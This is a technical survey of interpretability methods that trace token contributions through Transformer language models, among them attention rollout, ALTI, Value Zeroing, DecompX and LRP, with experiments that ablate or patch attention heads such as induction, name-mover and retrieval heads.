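Csordás and colleagues tested the importance of layers directly by skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half, where the blocks add relatively short vectors, had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They conclude that these later layers make independent adjustments to the next-word probabilities. For each layer they recorded the largest effect over all positions and prompts, so a layer that matters only occasionally would still count as important. Skipping a layer also removes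 its feed-forward block along with its attention.

Hu and colleagues appear to contradict this by reporting that late layers of Qwen2.5 have much less influence on the final predictions. But they skipped a layer at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones, and Csordás and colleagues also found little effect from late layers when they ran the test this way. A late layer's short contribution can be decisive for the next word but barely affect the words after it.

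Kobayashi and colleagues also use the low ratio to explain earlier findings by Michel et al. (2019) and Kovaleva et al. (2019) that removing many of a Transformer's heads, or replacing their learned weights with uniform ones, hardly hurt its performance. If attention contributes little to begin with, they argue, losing the learned patterns should do little harm. This may be part of the explanation, but a head with uniform weights still brings in information from the other positions, only in different proportions, and the remaining heads may make up for a removed one. The findings therefore show that the model can do without the particular weights in those heads, but not that it can do without the 18.8 per cent.

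## How token contributions are traced through many layers

The small amounts that attention adds in each layer build up, so a large weight on the position of "waste" in an upper layer also covers information from other words. Finding which input words contributed to the final vector requires tracing them through every layer. Tracing methods differ mainly in how much of the Transformer they include.

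### What a hidden state keeps of its own word

Brunner and colleagues measured how much of a token's identity survives in the 12-layer BERT and how much information from other tokens mixes in. They used the 408 sentence pairs in MRPC's development set, which contain 21,723 tokens.

To test whether a hidden state could still be matched to its original token, they compared it with the input vectors of all the tokens in the same text and picked the closest one. Hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and the share of correct picks then fell steadily. But when they first trained a linear map to turn hidden states back into input vectors, this method identified 93 per cent of tokens correctly even in the last layer. With 58 tokens in an average text, random guessing would be correct about 2 per cent of the time.

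Some of this success may come from position, because BERT's input vectors also encode where each token is in the sequence. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the map relies on more than position, since other work found that BERT discards much of the position information after layer 3. The way hidden states store a token's identity also changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 found the right token less than 70 per cent of the time in layers 11 and 12.

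To measure mixing, they calculated how strongly a small change in each input vector $e_j$ would move the hidden state $x_i^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$, and turned the results into shares:

$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\big\|\partial x_i^{(\ell)} / \partial e_j\big\|}{\sum_k \big\|\partial x_i^{(\ell)} / \partial e_k\big\|}$$

| Layer of BERT | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
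|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The word that labels a row of a last-layer heatmap thus accounts for about a tenth of what the hidden state responds to. In a text of 58 tokens, that is still six times what it would account for if every token contributed equally. Compounding BERT's context-mixing ratio over 12 layers gives a similar figure, roughly 8 per cent, although the two calculations measure different things. Much of the rest comes from nearby words, which contribute most at every depth, though distant words contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones.

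*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that a gradient measures only sensitivity and ignores the input vector. Shares computed from gradients therefore don't measure how much of a vector comes from each word. In any case, the finding that a word can be identified from a vector is compatible with the finding that it makes up little of that vector, since a small trace of the word can be enough to identify it.

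In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) draw the harsher conclusion that later hidden states no longer correspond to individual tokens. They compared hidden states with the original input vectors and found that the two pointed in increasingly different directions by the middle layers, but they give no figures for this drift and do not name the models. This evidence is also too weak to support their conclusion, because Brunner and colleagues saw the same drift in BERT and could still recover nearly every token with a linear map.

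In another, more useful check, Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks just as sensible after this scrambling, its appearance is poor evidence of what the model did with the words. But the researchers do not explain how they judged the structure, so the result justifies caution but does not measure the problem.

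### Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest way to trace words back to the input uses nothing but the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two versions of it. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one table of weights $A^{(\ell)}$ and then mixing in the residual connection, which they assume supplies half of every new vector:

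$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, in which every position draws only on itself. Attention rollout multiplies these tables together, from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

Take a model with two layers and a text of two tokens. In layer 1, position 1 has the attention weights (0.8, 0.2) and position 2 has (0.9, 0.1). In layer 2, the weights are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Mixing in the residual connection gives

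$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the product is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.28 \\ 0.56 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

A heatmap of layer 2 would show position 1 giving 80 per cent of its attention to position 2, but rollout assigns token 2 only 28 per cent. Rollout adds the two paths by which token 2 reaches position 1, one through position 1 itself ($0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$) and one through position 2 ($0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$). Token 1 gets the rest, partly because position 2 had already taken in a good deal of token 1 in the first layer.

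This result depends on the assumption that attention supplies half of each new vector. According to the measurements in the previous section, attention supplies far less in BERT. If it supplied a fifth in this example, token 2's share would drop from 0.28 to 0.16.

Attention flow uses the same tables but treats each number as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that token and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so token 2 can send 0.1 through position 1 and 0.4 through position 2, or 0.5 in total. Token 1 can send 0.6 and 0.4, or 1.0 in total. The two totals do not sum to one because flow considers each token separately. Flow is also much slower. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the length requires about sixteen times as much.

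### How rollout and flow did in tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small Transformer encoder, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token, ranked the tokens by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared the ranking with the attention of the special token that the classifier uses. They also compared the attention with gradients. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

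| Score | With the effect of replacing tokens | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout to the last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow to the last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow are far better than the last layer's weights, which people often plot, but hardly better than the first layer's weights in the replacement test. In the first layer each position still holds only its own token, so there is nothing to trace. Abnar and Zuidema also tried the methods on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, using 100 sentences. The correlations with gradients were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the three was much use there.

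In models that write from left to right, later positions can attend to early tokens but not the other way round, so both rollout and attention flow favour the beginning of the text. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for this first. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative decoders as a comparison for its own method, which alters attention inside the model and measures the effect on the output. It compared them by mean average precision, which is higher when the scores rank relevant material first. Rollout reached 23.1 and AtMan 73.7 on the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and 43.6 and 65.5 on a set of labelled images. The adaptation was AtMan's own, and rollout is at a disadvantage in such a test because its scores don't depend on which answer the model is giving. *AtMan* left out attention flow because it requires too much computation for large language models.

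### Replacing weights with measured contributions

In GlobEnc, Modarressi and colleagues also multiplied tables across layers, but filled them with vector lengths instead of attention weights. For every pair of positions in a layer, they computed the vector that position $j$ contributes to position $i$, including value vectors, all heads, the residual connection and the first normalisation. They then applied the second normalisation, split among the positions in the same way as the first, and entered the length of the resulting vector in the table. Because these tables include the actual residual connection, the method does not need to assume that it contributes half.

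GlobEnc's rank correlation with gradient times input was high on sentiment (0.77), natural language inference (0.78) and hate speech (0.72). GlobEnc also separately tested the effect of assuming that the residual connection contributes half, by replacing that half with the residual share measured at each position.

| Score, multiplied through BERT's layers | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
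| Attention weights, residual assumed to be half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual assumed to be half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, residual connection included | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The top row shows ordinary rollout, which does no better than chance on two of the three tasks. Correcting the residual share and using vector lengths instead of weights each help on all three tasks. Tracing through the layers also matters. On sentiment, the product of GlobEnc's tables for all twelve layers had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the last layer's table alone.

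All these figures measure agreement with a gradient method, which could be used directly instead. Modarressi and colleagues mention computing time as a reason not to, since gradient maps between all pairs of positions took about two hours for 256 sentences, while all the other methods together took five seconds. But the two hours were for maps of every layer. A gradient score for the input words alone needs only one backward pass, and that is the score GlobEnc is meant to match.

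### Distance instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argued against relying on vector length because it ignores direction and a few coordinates with extreme values dominate it. Their method, ALTI, scores each position's contribution after the residual connection and first normalisation, with the proximity score that Ferrando and Voita later used for Llama 2. The score is higher the closer the contribution is to the complete vector, with distance measured as the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. ALTI then multiplies the layers' tables as rollout does.

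Suppose three positions contribute the vectors (2, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3), which add up to (4, 0). Measured by vector length, the first position contributes least. Measured by distance from the sum, as in ALTI, it gets all the credit, because the other two vectors are further from (4, 0) than the zero vector is. ALTI correctly discounts the large second coordinates, which cancel, but it also gives those two positions no credit for supplying half of the first coordinate.

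Ferrando and colleagues judged the methods with an erasure test called comprehensiveness. They deleted the highest-ranked 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell each time:

$$\mathrm{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{:k\%})\big), \qquad B = \{0, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$$

Here $r_{:k\%}$ is the top $k$ per cent of tokens. Deleting no tokens has no effect, so the score cannot exceed 4/6, or about 0.67. The table shows results for BERT on two sentiment datasets and one verb-agreement dataset.

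| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Lengths, with residual connection and first normalisation | 0.134 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.197 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Adding value vectors, the real residual connection and the first normalisation nearly doubles rollout's score on SST-2 and more than doubles it on verb agreement. This is the clearest evidence that including the missing parts makes attribution more faithful. Adding the second normalisation as well helps on the two sentiment datasets but not on verb agreement, and its effect is far smaller than in the comparison with gradients. When Ferrando and colleagues added it to ALTI, almost nothing changed.

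How a contribution is measured matters at least as much as which parts are included. With the same parts, replacing length with straight-line distance raised the SST-2 score from 0.134 to 0.300, and summing absolute values instead raised it to 0.317. GlobEnc also scores slightly below gradient times input, the score it is meant to approximate, in this erasure test on SST-2 and verb agreement.

A companion test, sufficiency, measures how much of the probability is lost when only the highest-ranked tokens are kept, so lower scores are better. On SST-2, the scores were 0.270 for rollout, 0.125 for GlobEnc, 0.084 for integrated gradients and 0.044 for ALTI. Across all models and datasets, ALTI improved on integrated gradients by an average of 58 per cent in comprehensiveness and 38 per cent in sufficiency.

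These comparisons are less fair to gradient methods than they appear. Ferrando and colleagues reduced each token's gradient to a length or an average of absolute values, which discards the information about whether the token supports the prediction. ALTI also lacks this information because it stops at the last hidden state, before the classifier, so it would give the same scores for "positive" as for "negative". The test therefore shows ALTI's lead only over unsigned gradient scores. Deleting half the words also produces texts unlike anything in the training data, which is a general problem with erasure tests.

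### Removing a value vector but keeping the weights

GlobEnc and ALTI both leave out what the feed-forward block adds. Value Zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposed, includes it by running the layer again instead of taking it apart:

1. Run one layer normally and record the new hidden state $\tilde{x}_i$ at position $i$.
2. Set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head. Leave its query and key alone, so that all attention weights stay the same.
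3. Run the rest of the layer, including both normalisations and the feed-forward block, to get a new hidden state $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Score token $j$ by how far the direction of the hidden state has changed:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

The method zeroes only the token's value vector, which keeps the old hidden state that the residual connection carries forward. Removing the whole token from the layer's input would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights of every other token. The method then scales the scores in each row to sum to one and uses rollout to combine the layers.

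The tests used sentences in which a single cue word determines the right grammatical form. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", the model must choose between "do" and "does", and "do" is correct because "pictures" is plural. BERT chose correctly 96 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent after further training on the task, so it was presumably using the cue words.

Raw attention weights highlighted the cue words less than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors helped a lot. Including the residual connection and first normalisation in the calculation undid this gain and made it look as if BERT could not use the cues. Value Zeroing gave the cue words higher scores than any other context-mixing method in all layers.

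Agreement with cue words comes close to measuring plausibility, because people picked the cues, although the model's high accuracy here ties the cues to its behaviour. The paper therefore also reports how much the probability of the right form drops when each input token is blanked out in turn. The table gives the rank correlations between these drops and the scores after rollout.

| Score for BERT | Before further training | After further training |
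|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths of contributions | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths, with residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Lengths, with residual connection and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In these results, adding more parts to the calculation does not always make the scores more faithful. Including the residual connection makes them worse, and GlobEnc, which agreed closely with gradients, is no better than chance. One possible reason is that most words in these short sentences hardly affect the choice between two verb forms, so their ranking is close to random, which lowers every correlation. The scores are also compared with a standard other than gradients here, and the paper questions whether gradients are a good standard, since variants of them disagree with each other.

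The blank-out test suits Value Zeroing because both remove something and measure what changes, but the best correlation is only 0.31. Rollout may be partly responsible. Value Zeroing measures angles, and there is no particular reason why multiplying angles from 12 layers should give a word's share in the final vector.

### Carrying the vectors through to the prediction

All the methods so far reduce each contribution to one number per layer and then multiply the numbers, which loses information that affects the next layer's output. Suppose the hidden state at one position is (3, 1), of which token 1 supplied (3, 0) and token 2 supplied (0, 1). Measured by vector length, 75 per cent comes from token 1. If a head in the next layer has a value matrix that uses only the second coordinate, everything it passes on from this position comes from token 2, but multiplying the numbers would still attribute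 75 per cent of it to token 1.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors themselves. At every layer and position, the hidden state remains a sum with one vector for each input token:

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{i \Leftarrow k}^{(\ell)}$$

Attention and the residual connection act on each of these vectors separately. Leaving out the biases, token $k$'s part after the attention step is

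$$x_{i \Leftarrow k} + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_{j \Leftarrow k})$$

Normalisation splits over a sum as before, with the standard deviation held at its actual value. Only the activation function $g$ in the feed-forward block does not split this way. The survey *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) explains that such methods replace it with an approximation that does. One option is Kobayashi and colleagues' rule for feed-forward blocks, which multiplies all the parts of an input $z$ to $g$ by the same factor, $g(z)/z$.

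Finally, passing each token's vector through the classifier gives a signed score for each class. Suppose the final vector (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) from token 1 and (0, 1) from token 2. If the classifier multiplies the coordinates by −1 and 4, token 1 contributes −3 and token 2 contributes 4, for an output of 1. Token 1's vector is longer but counts against the prediction, which no measure of length or distance would show.

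Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently outperforms earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness. However, it needs a lot of memory because it keeps a vector for each pair of position and input token. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 hidden states per layer but requires a million of these vectors.

It also treats the attention weights as fixed. A word can influence a prediction by changing where a head attends, even if little of the word's own content reaches the output. The recurrent classifier for SNLI is an extreme case, because the second sentence affects its output only through the weights. A method that holds the weights fixed would give the whole second sentence a score of zero. GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing have the same limitation.

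### Propagating relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the opposite direction. It starts with the model's output, treats that number as a quantity of relevance, and distributes it backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Bach et al. (2015) developed it to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. The total stays the same at every layer:

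$$\sum_k R_k^{(0)} = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(\ell)} = \dots = f(x)$$

Where the model computes a sum $z = \sum_m z_m$, each term receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

$$R_m = \frac{z_m}{z}\,R$$

In the example above, the output 1 is the sum of −3 and 4, so the two coordinates of the hidden state receive −3 and 4, which then pass to tokens 1 and 2. Carrying the vectors forward gives the same result.

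The two methods agree because of how LRP propagates relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged. The sum before the activation then divides that relevance among its parts in proportion, which scales every part by $g(z)/z$. The two methods produce the same token scores if both hold the attention weights and standard deviations fixed and leave out the biases. LRP takes much less computation, because it needs one backward pass for each output instead of a vector for each pair of positions.

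Researchers extended layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to Transformers in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to a Transformer to find out which attention heads mattered, but stopped the propagation before the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations of a 2022 extension by Ali et al. applied the LRP rules only inside attention and skipped the feed-forward blocks.

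AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) has rules for the attention and normalisation steps too. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses it to study forecasting models, writes the calculation as

$$R(x) = x \odot \tilde{\nabla}_x f(x)$$

This is gradient times input, except that $\tilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient with small changes to the backward step at activation functions, attention and normalisation. At an activation function $g$, for example, the ordinary gradient uses the slope at $z$, while the modified one uses $g(z)/z$. If a word moves $z$ to a point where $g$ is flat, the word gets no credit under the ordinary gradient but still gets credit under the modified one.

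Each new kind of model used to require its own set of rules for propagating relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which attaches the rules to the basic operations recorded by the software that computes gradients. After a normal run, DynamicLRP goes backwards through this record and distributes relevance at each operation, so it does not depend on how the layers are arranged. This makes propagation easier to apply but does not settle which rules are faithful.

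### Attribution for language models in 2025 and 2026

In each comparison above, the best-scoring method was the one the paper proposed, so results that recur in other people's papers are more trustworthy. Rollout of plain attention weights did badly in the papers that proposed GlobEnc, ALTI and AtMan, and ALTI ranked above GlobEnc in the paper that proposed Value Zeroing. No outside test has confirmed that any one method is best. Most of the tests used BERT and related models on sentences or reviews.

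Even so, rollout is still used. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to Transformers that predict a number, but defines "influence" as what rollout encodes, not the exact evolution of the hidden states. Under that definition, the paper's claims are sound but explain less about the prediction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that methods combining attention with gradients generally perform better than attention alone.

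*Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies attribution to position as what earlier versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) lacked. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) deals with cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing words.

More recent methods for large language models often attribute the output to parts of the model, such as heads and feed-forward blocks, rather than to input words. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by training instead of deriving them from a formula. The model itself stays frozen. Every component gets a score, and each training step does the following:

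1. Draw a random number $k$ and convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to $k$.
2. Run the model on a text, and mix each component's normal output with its output on a second text that has a different right answer. A mask value of 1 keeps the normal output, and 0 replaces it completely.
3. Adjust the scores so that the model keeps giving the answer to the first text.

Components that the answer depends on get high scores because replacing them does the most damage. Since $k$ varies, the same scores have to work for small and large sets of components.

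Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers GPT-2 small and models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 8 billion parameters. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, averaged over sets of different sizes. The method scored 5.6 on the hidden test set, and the next-best method scored 1.95. In their own runs, it also significantly outperformed AttnLRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

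The size of the lead is hard to interpret. A score above 1 means that the reduced model prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which is an odd thing to reward. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a random order would score about 0.25. They therefore propose a second measure, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives small sets more weight. The benchmark also suits their method, which is trained on nearly the same objective that the benchmark measures. They consider this a strength because the method directly optimises for what one wants to know.

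The scores come from a whole dataset of similar texts, so they describe how a model performs a task, not why it gave one answer to one text, which is what people use heatmaps to find out. Arora and colleagues raise a doubt that also applies to single predictions. They cite a theorem by Bilodeau et al. (2024) showing that linear attribution methods whose scores add up exactly to the output, such as integrated gradients, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would behave if its input changed slightly.

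## What interventions on attention show in language models

Most methods for tracing words through a Transformer hold the attention weights fixed, so they cannot show what the model would have done if a head had attended to something else. Researchers can test this by changing the attention while the model runs. These experiments provide the best evidence for attention maps as explanations. For a few kinds of head, the map predicts what a language model will write next, and removing those heads can make the model fail.

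### Three ways to change attention

The simplest intervention removes a head. If each head $h$ gets a switch $\xi_h$, the attention step becomes

$$\mathrm{Attn}_i(X) = \sum_h \xi_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} f^{(h)}(x_j)$$

Setting a head's switch to 0 removes everything the head adds. But later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the text, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They instead replace the output with its average over similar texts, which is called mean ablation. This erases what varies between the texts, such as which name the head passes on, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name.

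To weaken attention between two positions, one adds a negative number $b$ to their score before the softmax. The weight then becomes

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{b}\,\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{ij} + e^{b}\,\alpha_{ij}}$$

A weight of 0.5 falls to 0.12 when $b = -2$, and to zero when $b = -\infty$, which blocks the connection. The softmax redistributes the lost weight among the other positions, so they all contribute more.

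Patching uses two texts, for example one about Mary and John and another about three unrelated people. Researchers record a head's output on the second text and insert it while the model processes the first. If the model's answer changes, it depended on that head's output. Wang and colleagues refine this into path patching, in which the inserted output reaches only certain later parts of the model, such as the queries of one other head.

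Removing a head or patching its output changes both the attention weights and the vectors they combine, so a large effect shows that the head matters but not that its attention pattern does. Removal experiments also need a control, usually removing the same number of random heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) draws the random heads from the same layers as the heads being studied, so that a difference between the two groups cannot be due to which layers they are in.

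### How many heads a model can lose

The first experiments suggested that most heads were dispensable. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-to-French Transformer and from a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed heads one at a time from the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 made a statistically significant difference, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations.

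Removing many heads at once did more harm. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each head's switch affected the model's loss, then removed them from the lowest-ranked up. The translator could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and BERT about 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply after that. The translator depended most on the heads that draw on the source sentence. Keeping only the best of these heads in the last layer lowered its BLEU score, which compares translations with human ones, by 13.56 points from 36.05.

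Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that when two heads do the same job, removing only one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* connected the importance of heads to their attention maps. In English-to-Russian translators, some encoder heads nearly always attended to the word just before or after. Others followed grammar. The best head for linking verbs to their objects did so 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a guess from the usual word order. The researchers then gave every encoder head a learned switch and trained the encoder further with a penalty on open switches. With 38 of the 48 heads gone, BLEU fell by only 0.15, and the heads with recognisable jobs went last. (Kadem and Zheng list heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important,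 which reverses the original finding.)

The encoder continued training as heads were removed, and some of the remaining heads took over the functions of others. The experiment therefore shows that a translation model can work with ten encoder heads, but the original model may have relied on more.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe one type of head exactly enough to predict what it will do on a new text. An induction head continues a repetition. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. Treating each word as one token, this takes two heads in different layers:

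1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of "Mrs" to the hidden state at "Dursley".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head computes a query that matches positions with a record of "Mrs" before them.
3. The key at "Dursley" contains this record, so "Dursley" gets a high attention weight.
4. The value and output matrices turn the hidden state at "Dursley" into a vector that raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

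Induction heads work on any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues test for them with repeated random sequences. To count as an induction head, a head must find where the current token appeared earlier, attend to the token that followed it there, and raise that token's score.

The mechanism also explains mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After a model forms induction heads during training, it gets worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter", because it predicts "Dursley" again.

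Olsson and colleagues suspect that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, which is what models learn from the text they are given. They measure it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement.

They also changed the design of the models. A model with one layer cannot have an induction head, because there is no earlier layer to record the previous token. But it can if each key also includes part of the key before it:

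$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(a)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $a$ is a number the head learns, and $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. This is strong evidence because the change supplies exactly the missing step.

The evidence for large models is weaker. More than 75 per cent of a model's final in-context learning develops during the short part of training in which induction heads appear, but other mechanisms may form at the same time. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found that, in the 66-billion-parameter model OPT-66B, heads unimportant for in-context learning also scored low on the attention test for induction heads. This correlation fits the hypothesis but does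 not prove that induction heads cause in-context learning.

### Heads that copy a name

Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs a whole task. A typical text is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of such texts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the same model and task, perhaps because it requires the correct name to be more probable than every other word, not just the other name.

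Working backwards from the answer with path patching, Wang and colleagues found this chain of steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or to the word after it, and record that the name is a repeat.
2. At the last word, "to", other heads attend to the second "John" and collect this record. They are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
3. The record changes the queries of three name-mover heads, so that they attend to "Mary" instead of "John". They copy "Mary" to the output.

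The name movers gave the right name an average weight of 0.59. The more weight a name got, the more the head raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also computed what each head would add if it put all its weight on one name. For each name mover, that name was among the five most likely next tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

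Removing all three name movers shrank the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over, including some that had not copied the right name before. Path patching had revealed the name movers' direct effect because it did not let other heads react. A small effect from removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head did nothing in the normal run.

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" earlier in the text should make it more likely to answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause and comparing the result with that of adding a sentence about John.

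| Text | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of John | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of Mary | 23.4% |

The paper acknowledges that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the mechanism. But the control makes it hard to attribute the result to the extra sentence alone.

Wang and colleagues' account is still incomplete. When mean ablation removed every head except the account's 26, the model kept 87 per cent of the right name's lead. But removing some sets of these 26 heads affected the full model and the reduced one very differently, so the full model must have other ways of solving the task.

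### Retrieval heads in long texts

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar heads in larger models with at least 6 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen. They hid a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the models a question that only this sentence answered. One hidden sentence named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity in San Francisco.

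A head copies a token if the model writes that token while the head's highest weight is on the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copies}}{\text{tokens in the hidden sentence}}$$

A head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. When scores were averaged over about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. Later versions of a model, such as one trained further on longer texts, had largely the same retrieval heads as the original. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this copying score.

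When models had to find new sentences hidden in long texts, removing the 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores brought every model's test score below 50 per cent. Removing 50 random heads did much less harm. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a park. After losing only some of its retrieval heads, a model could still mention the sandwich but leave out the park. After losing more, it made up a fluent answer, such as going to the beach.

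In the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the same heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. F1 on questions about recent news articles fell by up to 23.1 per cent, while removing random heads had no significant effect. Removing these heads also made the model worse at reasoning problems when it wrote out its steps, but made little difference when it gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues think the model relies on knowledge stored in its feed-forward blocks when it answers directly.

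Retrieval heads also come closest to explaining a single answer. When the intact model copied the wrong passage, its retrieval heads were attending to the wrong part of the text, and when it made something up, they were attending mostly to the first token, an attention sink. The attention weights of these few heads can therefore show whether an answer came from the document, though averaging over all heads would largely hide this.

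### What an attention map leaves out

Even for heads whose function is known, the weights show only where information came from. GPT-2 small also has two heads that attend to names as the name movers do but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident. Two heads whose heatmaps show the same bright square at "Mary" can therefore have opposite effects on the answer, and only their value and output matrices show the difference.

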